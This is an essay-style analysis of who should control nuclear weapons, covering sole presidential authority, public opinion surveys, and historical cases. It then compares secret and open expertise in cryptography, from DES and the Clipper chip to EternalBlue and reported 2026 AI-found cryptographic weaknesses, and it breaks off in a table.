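In 1946 Truman said publicly that by law only the president could authorise the use of the bomb. Voters continued to believe roughly this. Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016) recalls that campaign commercials in the 1964 election urged them to choose the candidate with the steadier hand. They did not know that some generals could also order a nuclear attack in an emergency.

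Eisenhower had a reasonable motive for delegating, but the case for keeping the delegation secret is weaker. An enemy who knew that commanders could retaliate without the president would have had less to gain by killing him, so secrecy made the policy a weaker deterrent. The government could have admitted that the instructions existed while keeping their exact terms and the commanders' names secret.

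### Schlesinger and Milley

In the summer of 1974 President Nixon was facing impeachment, drinking heavily and behaving erratically. He said he could pick up the telephone and "in 25 minutes 70 million people will be dead", according to Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told military officials to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order from Nixon. The missile crews knew nothing about this instruction, and Blair (2020) questions in *Loose Cannons* who was really in charge.

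A similar worry arose after President Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi spoke to General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, about nuclear weapons. Milley told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if Trump ordered a strike. He also called his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not planning an attack. That September, he told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, but not in the chain of command.

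Schlesinger claimed a veto that the law did not give him. Milley asked only to be told, and the normal procedure would have included him in the conference anyway. Neither could have relied on his instruction, because officers had no duty to follow it if the president gave a lawful order. The two men may well have made the country safer. But if Schlesinger's instruction had worked, an unelected official would have taken control of the arsenal from an elected president without voters knowing.

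### How other countries arrange it

In every nuclear-armed state for which van Buuren found information, the executive decides whether to order a nuclear strike. In France, two military officials verify the president's order. Israel requires two people to authorise a launch. This protects against one person's sudden impulse, but it involves nobody from the legislature or the public.

Countries differ more in what happens if an attack kills the leader. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which their captains open only after a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. The public knows how the navy chooses these captains but not what the letters tell them to do. France appears to have arranged for the power to pass to an unelected official, the *inconnu de province* or "anonymous provincial", whose name is secret so that an enemy cannot find him. This secrecy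 also prevents French voters from holding him accountable.

India plans to retaliate only after a delay, which could give a surviving government time to reassemble and consult more widely. But the government might never reassemble, or an enemy might invade first. Britain and France might gain less from retaliating quickly than the United States would, at least once a war had started. In the 1950s British officials estimated that ten large hydrogen bombs could effectively destroy their country, after which striking back would save almost nobody.

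### Scarry's two gates

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor, argues in her book *Thermonuclear Monarchy* that no arrangement of this kind can be constitutional. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, which she describes as one of two gates a war must pass through. The other is the population, because a government that needs soldiers cannot fight for long if they refuse to fight. For example, about 250,000 men deserted from the Confederate army in the American Civil War, and she counts this as a large part of why the South lost.

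Nuclear weapons let a leader avoid both gates. Scarry calls them "out-of-ratio" weapons because very few people can use them to kill a very large number. She points out that Congress has not formally declared war since their invention, and thinks that losing this responsibility has weakened Congress in everything else it does. She wants the weapons abolished. Until then, she suggests that presidents report every year how often they considered using them, since the public learned of most past cases only after 30 or 40 years.

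Her point about soldiers is persuasive, because public opposition can't slow a missile, but her history of Congress is less convincing. Presidents fought long wars in Korea and Vietnam without a declaration of war, and those wars needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers, many of them conscripts, so nuclear weapons can't be the whole reason Congress gave up its role. Many lawyers also accept that a president may repel a sudden attack without waiting for Congress, which makes the constitutional argument much stronger against first use than against retaliation.

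### What the weapons make unavoidable

Van Buuren distinguishes between conflicts with democracy that come from nuclear weapons themselves and those that come from beliefs about strategy. The test is whether citizens can control a decision by electing representatives, working through organisations such as parties and unions, or taking part directly.

| Conflict with democracy | Where it comes from | What could reduce it |
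|---|---|---|
| One leader decides on first use | Choice | Including legislators or judges |
| One leader decides on retaliation | The belief that a reply must be fast and certain | Planning for a delayed reply |
| Leaders hide whether they would carry out their threats | The belief that deterrence needs a visible will to fight | Relying on the existence of the arsenal to deter |
| Governments hide costs and accidents | A broad view of what must be secret | Limiting secrecy to technical details |
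| Citizens cannot halt a nuclear war once it starts | The weapons | Nothing short of disarmament |
| A war may destroy the courts and elections that would judge it | The weapons | Nothing short of disarmament |
| People in other countries have no say | The weapons | Nothing short of disarmament or a world government |

The most awkward problem is that a president who secretly resolves not to order nuclear retaliation cannot say so without weakening the threat. Voters who want their country to threaten retaliation but never carry it out are in the same position. A candidate who agrees with them must sound the same as one who would retaliate, so they cannot tell which one to vote for. They could avoid this problem only by trusting that the existence of the weapons alone will frighten an enemy.

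The point about people in other countries may apply too broadly. Conventional wars, trade policy and carbon emissions also affect foreigners who have no vote, and few people conclude that democracies cannot decide these matters. Van Buuren's other two unavoidable conflicts are more specific to nuclear weapons. A democracy can usually remove a leader who starts a foolish conventional war and then make peace, but it may not survive a nuclear war long enough to do either.

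Eisenhower's instructions fail Dahl's test for safe delegation, which requires that people understand its terms, because the public did not know it had given generals any power. The president's sole authority today comes closer to real delegation because its outline is public and voters can replace the president every four years. But voters cannot know how a president would use that power, and they cannot take that power back after a launch. Allies under American protection have even less control. In the 1980s, the Dutch held the largest protests in their history to oppose nuclear weapons, but the United States still secretly replaced the ones it kept in the Netherlands.

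### Proposals to limit the president

In a 2023 poll, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Most current proposals would limit only first use, leaving the president free to answer a nuclear attack. In January 2025 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill that would require Congress to approve a nuclear first strike. In May Representative Scott Peters introduced one that would require the defense secretary to certify to Congress that an order for such a strike was valid and legal. The law professor Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts would also have the attorney general certify that the order was legal, except when the country is under attack.

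Knight-Boyle objects that under a certification law, officials might disagree about whether an attack was imminent, and that the delay could weaken deterrence. She also thinks it undemocratic to give unelected officials an effective veto. But the present system already relies on unelected officers to refuse illegal orders, which they would have to do in private and at risk of punishment. A certification law would at least make clear who is responsible for checking an order. A better objection is that the president appoints the defense secretary and might choose someone who would never refuse.

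Congress may also lack the power to pass such a law. The Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* describes this as unresolved. The constitutional case against such a law is strongest once a war has begun, when the president's powers as commander in chief are widest.

Other proposals would give the president more time. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and the policy analyst Tom Collina want to take land-based missiles off alert, so that a false alarm could not lead to a launch within minutes. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems often fail when crews switch them back on, and that in a crisis both sides would race to get their missiles ready first. Under another proposal, the president would decide during an attack but delay the launch by some hours. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt this.

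Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available system as long as nuclear weapons exist. This conclusion is more convincing for retaliation, where every alternative takes longer, than for first use. Requiring consent might prevent a disastrous first strike, and the drawbacks would mostly be some lost flexibility and some worry among allies.

Few members of Congress have signed the bills, and a president is unlikely to approve a limit on presidential power, so supporters would probably need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. The war with Iran revived the argument in 2026. Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that Trump had many of the psychological traits that might lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely. Trump had told the United Nations the year before that "we just can't ever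 use them".

In June both houses voted to end American involvement in the war, by 215 to 208 and 50 to 48. The resolution lacked the force of law, and the fighting continued (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026, *Hold Fast*). By November more than 200 organisations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*). Meanwhile, Elbridge Colby, a senior defence official, testified that the Pentagon was "increasing options available to the President" for deterring or responding to a nuclear crisis (Klippenstein, 2026, *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*).

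## Would the public have decided better?

A president with sole authority might be more or less willing to start a war than most people would be. Small groups made nearly all the decisions about nuclear weapons, so they also made nearly all the mistakes. A list of those mistakes can't show whether a larger group would have made fewer.

### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied majority votes between two options, one of which is correct. He showed that if voters judge independently and each has the same chance of being right, greater than one half, then adding voters makes the majority more reliable, and a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

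If three experts are each right 80% of the time, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. A majority of 1,001 citizens who are each right 55% of the time, little better than a coin toss, is right about 99.9% of the time, because on average about 551 of them vote correctly and chance rarely moves the total by as much as 50 votes. For the same reason, if each citizen is right only 45% of the time, the majority is almost never right.

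The result also depends on the members being about equally accurate. If two of the 55% citizens join the three experts, the majority of the five is right only 84.7% of the time. This seems to favour guardians, if a country can tell who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a reply by the philosopher David Estlund. He grants that some people judge better than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people they ruled could fairly object.

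Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Voters who mark their ballots alone have still read the same news, so a misleading story can make many of them wrong together. Experts have this problem too. The reviewers' shared training left them with the same blind spots, and three experts who all follow one briefing are right only as often as the briefing is.

Suppose the evidence citizens can see points to the right answer on 70% of questions and to the wrong answer on the other 30%. If each citizen is right 55% of the time on the first group and 45% of the time on the second, one citizen is right 52% of the time overall, and a majority of 1,001 is right about 70% of the time. Adding more citizens would hardly help, because the majority would still be wrong on almost all the questions where the evidence is misleading.

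| Who decides | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Three experts, judging independently | 89.6% |
| Three experts who all follow one briefing | 80% |
| 1,001 citizens, evidence never misleading | 99.9% |
| 1,001 citizens, evidence misleading on 5% of questions | 95% |
| 1,001 citizens, evidence misleading on 30% of questions | 70% |
| 1,001 citizens, evidence always misleading | under 0.1% |

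With these invented numbers, the independent experts do better than the citizens if public evidence is misleading on more than about 10% of questions. Secrecy can easily determine whether a country passes that threshold. In 1960, for example, American voters heard a lot about a "missile gap", but officials did not tell them that spy flights over the Soviet Union had found evidence against it. Voters who followed the news closely may well have been more likely to be wrong than right about the gap. Officials could then have cited the voters' mistake to justify secrecy, even though secrecy had helped cause it.

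Condorcet's result applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether the Soviet Union had more missiles. There may be no correct answer to whether a country should accept a higher risk of war so that more people would survive one. Voters may also be answering different questions, some about the common good and others about their own interests. A larger vote on such a tradeoff might be fairer, but there is no good reason to call it more accurate.

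### What Americans say about using the bomb

Giving ordinary people a say over nuclear weapons would be safer if they were strongly averse to using them. The political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested for this aversion in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a Syrian laboratory, which the United States could attack with conventional or nuclear missiles. About 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both options had a 90% chance of success, and about half did when the conventional strike's chance was 45%.

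Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, then recreated the choice Truman faced in 1945. In their scenario, Iran attacks American forces, and the United States invades but gets stuck. It can either march on Tehran and lose 20,000 more soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on another city to shock Iran into surrender. About 56% of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% when it would kill two million. Nearly 60% said they would approve if the president used it, whichever death toll they had read. Sagan told an audience at Harvard that the lack of any drop in approval was "politically, I think, very significant" (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

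Some people therefore approve of a strike that they wouldn't have chosen. In two other experiments, summarized by the War Prevention Initiative, support for a nuclear attack was also higher when the president had made the decision. This weakens the hope that public disapproval will restrain a president, since many voters would probably support a decision that they would have advised against.

These scenarios make the bomb look unusually attractive. Respondents read that it will work, they choose between two options, and Iran has no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. In experiments summarised by the War Prevention Initiative, support fell when people read vivid descriptions of the weapons' effects or learned that the enemy might retaliate. The political scientist Charli Carpenter has challenged the gloomier reading of the surveys. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, a blog post that includes her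 comments, she reports that 83% of Americans consider the use of nuclear weapons illegal, unchanged since 2017. She also reports that reminding people of the law lowers their support for a strike.

Reminders might not work, though, when people also hear counterarguments. Sagan and Valentino later showed people claims for and against a nuclear strike together, as they would hear them in a real debate. According to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, the Stanford security centre where Sagan works, counterarguments cancelled most of the effects, and legal and moral points had much less effect than a warning about precedent. People who considered that other countries might copy the United States and use nuclear weapons against it or its allies remained less willing to support a strike.

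Americans judge a strike by the weapon used as well as by its results. In *Too Brutal for War*, Herzog (2026) varied the expected civilian deaths, the chance of success and the type of weapon separately. Deaths mattered most, but people also judged some weapons worse than others even when the other features of the strike were the same. This looks like a real aversion to those weapons, though a large enough military advantage can outweigh it.

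*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) tested how large the advantage has to be by giving 2,957 American adults, in late 2024, versions of the Iran scenario with different numbers of expected American deaths. A strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians was preferred by 13.8% of respondents when the text mentioned no American deaths, and by half when it predicted 40,000. Support for a strike that would kill two million rose from 14.8% to 35.9% across the same two versions. Overall, about 70% of answers favoured continuing the ground war. Respondents showed more restraint than Sagan and Valentino found, but they were paid volunteers from an online panel and most had been to college, so the difference may not mean that Americans have become more cautious.

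Their restraint was also easy to weaken. Of the people who could choose only between the ground war and the strike that would kill two million, 27.6% chose the strike. When the researchers added the smaller strike as a third option, 40% chose one of the two strikes. One person who found the smaller strike better called it "kind of like a bargain". A president who picks from a book of prepared plans may be swayed in the same way, and a single officer could do this by adding a terrible plan that makes the next one look moderate.

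Fewer studies cover other countries. Lawfare reports that in China, Britain, France and Israel, as in the United States, about half the public or more would support a nuclear strike that gave their country a military advantage. Russians seem more cautious. The Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* reports that 71% would oppose a strike on a military target in Ukraine, even if refraining had serious consequences, and 64% would oppose even a demonstration explosion. People in an autocracy may hide their opinions from pollsters, but most of these respondents disagreed with the experts calling for a strike.

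### Are officials more careful?

The atomic bombing of Japan allows one direct comparison between the public and Truman. In a 1945 poll cited in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, 53.5% of Americans supported dropping both bombs. Another 22.7% wished Truman had quickly used many more before Japan could surrender, so nearly a quarter of the public was more willing to use the weapon than he was, since he had stopped after Nagasaki. By 2015, only 2.9% wanted many more bombs and 28.5% supported dropping both. The 1945 respondents had learned of the weapon only weeks or months before, mostly from the government that had used it.

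Recent surveys also favour the officials. In *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, Logan (2025) ran the same kind of experiment on the American public and on a group of US military officers and strategists, and found the officers and strategists significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. British members of Parliament are also more averse to nuclear strikes than the British public. The political scientist Reid Pauly found a similar reluctance in the records of American war games from the Cold War, in which officials and officers played out crises and seldom chose nuclear weapons.

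Logan's results also suggest why officers and the public answered differently. Citizens who knew more about nuclear weapons, or cared more about the subject, answered more like the officers, so knowledge may make people more cautious. If it does, a government that wants a cautious public should tell it more about the weapons. Most Americans would like to learn more about nuclear policy, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. But the causation could run the other way, since people who already dislike the weapons may be more likely to read about them.

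Officials also respond to public opinion. Researchers asked American government employees in policy jobs to imagine advising the president after an Iranian chemical attack that had killed about 4,700 US troops. Of those who had read that the public strongly supported a nuclear response, 57% said they were likely to recommend one, compared with 34% of those who had read that the public opposed it. Among 103 British members of Parliament, the figures were 35% and 19%, but the group was so small that the difference could be due to chance. Public opinion had less effect when the enemy had already used a nuclear weapon.

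So officials are probably safer judges of a single nuclear strike than the public, but how much safer is uncertain. The employees in that experiment held fairly ordinary jobs, and a third of them would have recommended using nuclear weapons first even when the public opposed it.

### The hydrogen bomb

In 1949 and 1950 a small group decided in private whether the United States should build the hydrogen bomb, a far more destructive weapon than the atomic bomb. After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, some American physicists and officials wanted a crash programme to build it. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers met under Oppenheimer at the end of October. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight who attended advised against the effort.

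Six of the eight members present at the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee wrote that the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb, because it could become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop one. The five commissioners split three to two against the programme, while Senator McMahon and the Joint Chiefs of Staff pressed for it. On January 31, 1950, Truman met three advisers for about seven minutes, asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead.

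The public knew of the project because a senator had let it slip on television in November, but the advisers' report stayed secret until the 1970s. The insiders with the best technical knowledge were the most cautious people in the argument, and secrecy kept their case from the public. This fits poorly with the view that secrecy protects reckless insiders from sensible outsiders.

Open debate might not have changed the decision. Polls soon after the announcement showed that a large majority of Americans wanted the bomb. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had begun working on a Soviet version in 1948, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. But the Americans polled had not heard why the government's own scientists objected. Whether to build a weapon that could destroy whole populations was largely a moral question,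 on which neither physicists nor the three men who advised Truman had special authority. Proposing Fermi and Rabi's pledge would have carried little risk, and since no workable design existed until 1951, a few months of public argument would probably have done little harm.

### Six days in October

The best case for private deliberation is the Cuban missile crisis. On October 16, 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. For six days he and a small group of advisers secretly discussed how to respond. At first most of them, including Kennedy, leaned towards an air strike. By the time he told the public on October 22, he had chosen a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down. In December, Kennedy said that if they had had to act in the first 24 hours, they probably wouldn't have chosen as prudently.

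Secrecy also helped end the crisis. On October 27 Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. That evening the president's brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles would be gone within a few months, provided Moscow never presented this as a trade. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba. An open bargain would have angered Turkey and other allies, and perhaps Congress, so Kennedy might not have dared to make it.

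The group's success was partly luck. American intelligence thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were more than 40,000, along with roughly 100 nuclear weapons for use on the battlefield or against ships. The Joint Chiefs, the military specialists, urged an air strike followed by an invasion, and Soviet troops might have used those weapons against the invaders. Kennedy, an elected politician, overruled the Chiefs. It isn't obvious that voters would have sided with them. In a Gallup poll in the spring of 1961, before missiles were found in Cuba, about two-thirds of Americans opposed sending US troops to overthrow its leader, Fidel Castro.

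Earlier secrecy had also helped cause the crisis. Most Americans did not know that the United States had been running a covert sabotage campaign against Cuba, which was one reason Khrushchev gave Castro missiles. American officials then kept denying the trade long after the danger had passed. The speechwriter Theodore Sorensen admitted only in 1989 that he had edited it out of Robert Kennedy's memoir. Meanwhile, Americans believed that firmness alone had made the Soviet Union retreat. Even Lyndon Johnson, then vice president, did not know about the trade, and he took the lesson that firmness works into the Vietnam War. The crisis is a strong argument for letting leaders deliberate in private for six days, but it does little to justify hiding the trade for 27 years.

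### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa built and gave up its nuclear weapons in secret. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered an end to the programme. Engineers took apart six finished bombs and an unfinished seventh, and in July 1991 the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs only in March 1993. By keeping quiet, he avoided a fight with officers and right-wing politicians who might have tried to save the weapons while he was negotiating the end of white rule.

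This is good evidence that a few people can disarm a country quickly when they want to, but weaker evidence that the public would have obstructed them. Black South Africans, the great majority, could not vote for the government that built the bombs, and no citizen of any colour could object to a programme that the government was hiding. The African National Congress (ANC), which won the first free election in 1994, has kept to the treaty. Critics suspect that de Klerk mainly wanted to stop the ANC from inheriting the bombs. His government also destroyed most of the programme's records, which made it much harder for international inspectors to confirm that no material was missing.

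The decision was also easier because the threats the bombs were supposed to deter were disappearing as Cuban troops left Angola and the Cold War ended.

### Marching against the bomb

The public did better on slower questions, especially when people could see the harm. After Castle Bravo scattered fallout across the Pacific in 1954, campaigners in many countries demanded an end to nuclear tests. The American chemist Linus Pauling gathered the signatures of about 11,000 scientists, and volunteers in St. Louis collected baby teeth to test for fallout. In November 1961, tens of thousands of women in American cities left their homes and jobs for a day to protest. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

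Campaigners against nuclear testing were right about fallout well before the Atomic Energy Commission admitted how far it spread, and the 1963 test ban treaty sharply reduced fallout. But public pressure was only part of the reason for the treaty. Kennedy wanted one for his own reasons, partly to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and early letters to Congress were heavily against it. His administration helped organise a campaign for it before the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The public also lost interest once testing moved underground and the danger was out of sight, and the United States exploded more bombs after the treaty than before it.

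In the early 1980s, campaigners demanded a "freeze", in which both superpowers would stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people marched for it in New York in June 1982, and that November voters approved it in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot. In western Europe, huge crowds protested against new American missiles that NATO planned to station there in response to Soviet ones. NATO deployed them anyway from late 1983. Four years later, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty requiring both sides to destroy all their land-based missiles of that class.

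NATO's defenders say that the deployment gave Moscow a reason to bargain, and that the freeze the marchers wanted would have left the Soviet missiles in place if adopted in 1982. This is a serious objection. The marchers can answer that Reagan first offered to give up the whole class of missiles in November 1981, just after huge demonstrations in European capitals, and that some of his advisers liked the offer because they expected Moscow to refuse it. Both accounts may be true. The crowds were probably wrong about the best way to remove the missiles, but they put pressure on leaders to try.

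### Eighty years without nuclear use

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 9, 1945. Defenders of elite control can fairly point out that small groups were in charge throughout, including during several crises and some lost wars. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1% each year, independently, the chance of eighty years without it would have been 45%. At 2% a year it would have been 20%, and at 3.7% about 5%. The record is therefore evidence against a risk of more than three or four percent a year, but it is quite consistent with a risk of 1%, which most people would find alarming. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because a large nuclear war would have left fewer people to draw the opposite conclusion.

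The record also doesn't show whose judgment deserves the credit. Fear of retaliation would restrain a foolish leader as well as a wise one, and some false alarms ended well because a junior officer doubted the warning on a screen. Public feeling may have helped too. In March 1953 Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" around atomic weapons, which suggests that they felt constrained by it.

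But the public has sometimes been less restrained than its leaders. Early in the Korean War, only about a quarter of Americans favoured using the atomic bomb. By November 1951, with the war at a stalemate, about half told Gallup they would use it on military targets. Truman had atomic bombs and the authority to use them, but he did not use them in Korea.

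## What happened when code-breaking and dangerous biology were restricted?

Nobody can know how the Cold War would have gone if the public had controlled nuclear weapons. Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, allows a closer comparison between restricted and open expertise, because government agencies and university researchers have worked on the same problems since the 1970s. We can often tell who found a flaw first and what they did about it. Biology allows a rougher comparison, but the stakes are higher because an epidemic, unlike a bad cipher, can't be withdrawn.

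### Why cryptographers publish their ciphers

A cipher combines an algorithm, a fixed recipe for scrambling messages, with a key, a secret number its users can change. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even after the enemy learns how it works, so that only the key has to be secret. An army can change a stolen key in minutes, while replacing an algorithm built into millions of devices takes years.

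Publishing a cipher also attracts people who want to break it. Designers are poor judges of their own work, since anyone can invent a cipher that they can't break themselves. Cryptographers therefore trust an algorithm only after ambitious rivals have attacked it for years and failed. Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that this stress-testing makes cryptography stronger.

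In 1997 the US standards agency, NIST, invited cryptographers everywhere to propose a new standard cipher and attack one another's proposals. It chose a design by two Belgians, and in 2003 the National Security Agency (NSA) approved that cipher for top-secret information. The NSA could have used its own secret designs instead, so its approval is good evidence for open review. In a later contest, a candidate called SIKE survived years of scrutiny before two researchers in Belgium broke it in 2022, in about an hour on an ordinary computer and before it could become a standard.

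Secret ciphers often turn out to be weak when outsiders examine them. Police forces and power companies in many countries have used TETRA radios since the 1990s. Dutch researchers extracted the radios' secret ciphers and reported in 2023 that one of them, meant for export, shortened its 80-bit key to 32 bits. That leaves about four billion possible keys, few enough for a cheap computer to try them all. The designers may have weakened the cipher on purpose to satisfy export rules, but the customers didn't know it was weak.

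### The secret that strengthened DES

The strongest example in favor of secret expertise in cryptography is the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. IBM designed it and the NSA helped assess it. The algorithm was public, but IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the substitution tables at its core. Many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages encrypted with DES.

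In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new way to attack ciphers, called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the encrypted versions differ. In a weak cipher, some differences turn up too often and reveal information about the key. The method broke several other ciphers easily, but DES resisted it surprisingly well, and most changes to its unexplained tables made DES weaker.

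Don Coppersmith of IBM explained why in 1994. His team had discovered the same method by 1974 and had designed the tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the method secret because it would work against many other ciphers. Users of DES therefore had thirteen years of protection from an attack that no outsider knew about. But the secrecy also kept other designers from learning that they needed to guard against it, including the Japanese designers of FEAL, a cipher published in 1987.

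The outsiders were right about a simpler problem, the short key. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. In 1998 a civil liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, spent less than $250,000 building a key-searching machine that found a key in 56 hours. Trying every key would have taken it about nine days. Each extra bit doubles that time, so trying every 64-bit key would have taken more than six years.

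A Senate inquiry found in 1978 that the NSA had persuaded IBM that the shorter DES key was long enough. Since the NSA breaks codes as well as making them, it may have preferred a cipher that only a rich government could crack. If so, the agency would not have considered the short key a mistake, though bank customers might have. DES is therefore better evidence for using secret knowledge to improve a public design than for letting the people with that knowledge settle the design alone.

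### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police decrypt them. Two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's key. During a call, the chip would send a block of data that let officers with a warrant recover the key to the conversation. The NSA kept the cipher secret, but the government let five outside cryptographers examine it, and they found nothing wrong with it.

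The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, experimented with a test device and found a flaw in the part meant to give the police access. The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to confirm that the block of data was genuine, so a random fake had one chance in 2^16, or 65,536, of passing. Blaze's equipment needed about 42 minutes on average to find a fake that passed. Someone could then use the government's strong encryption without giving the police a way to decrypt the messages.

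This was an error even by the controllers' own standards, since police access was the whole reason for the chip. The NSA replied that criminals would probably choose simpler ways around it, which was true but a weak defence. Hardly anyone bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

The five reviewers had not been careless. They had reported on the cipher, which held up fairly well. After the NSA published it in 1998, academics soon found attacks on versions with up to 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but not on the full cipher. Blaze found the mistake because he was free to test any part of the system he chose.

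### EternalBlue

Clipper failed before many people depended on it. EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in how Microsoft Windows shares files, did far more damage. The NSA reportedly used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft, and former officials told *The Washington Post* that it had produced an extraordinary amount of intelligence.

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it in April 2017. The NSA had apparently warned Microsoft once it learned of the theft, and Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. On May 12 a program called WannaCry, which the American and British governments blame on North Korea, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. British hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. In June Russian military hackers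 used the same tool in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world and cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate.

The NSA had used the flaw for years, and an earlier warning would have left fewer machines vulnerable, even if its defenders can say that the thief and the attackers caused this damage and that hospitals had two months to install the repair. Using a secret tool can also reveal it to others. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that Chinese hackers had used versions of some of the NSA's tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers leak, perhaps after observing an American attack.

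### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

In 2026 private companies found flaws that could matter more than EternalBlue, and they told the government promptly. Much of the internet's encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so governments had already begun switching to "post-quantum" algorithms that rely on other problems. In June President Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the switch, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems.

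On December 2 the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted a faster switch to new encryption. Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*, notes that the NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms at risk. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call that day, according to Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

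On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed". The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They planned to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

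On December 5, the two companies said that the undisclosed weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice results Anthropic had published on November 30. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind some of the new post-quantum standards, so the published results concerned the replacements for current encryption. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had shared these results privately earlier in November. Outside cryptographers concluded that the new lattice attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical.

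The official silence left outsiders to guess. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, by the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), collects the guesses as of December 7. One respected programmer inferred from the NSA's guidance that someone had found a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, a common type of encryption, without a quantum computer. The security analyst Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one such curve was "broken", though cryptographers use that word for any attack that works better than the designers intended. The NSA's guidance does not settle the matter, because the agency told operators to remove several algorithms without saying that anyone had weakened them (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

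Even a real discovery may not let anyone read messages. Schneier's *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026), written before the announcement, stressed that a publishable result can be far from one that breaks real traffic. He then wrote in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that the NSA's advice surprised him because the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new. An engineer choosing between an old algorithm with a secret flaw and a new one with less testing would want to know how bad the flaw is.

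### Warning people without handing out the attack

The companies had options between saying nothing and publishing everything. The table shows how long attackers could exploit a weak algorithm if defenders need 24 months to replace it after a warning and rivals will find the flaw on their own in 12 months.

| What the finder does | Attackers have the method | Replacement finished | Months exposed |
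|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the method at once | Month 0 | Month 24 | 24 |
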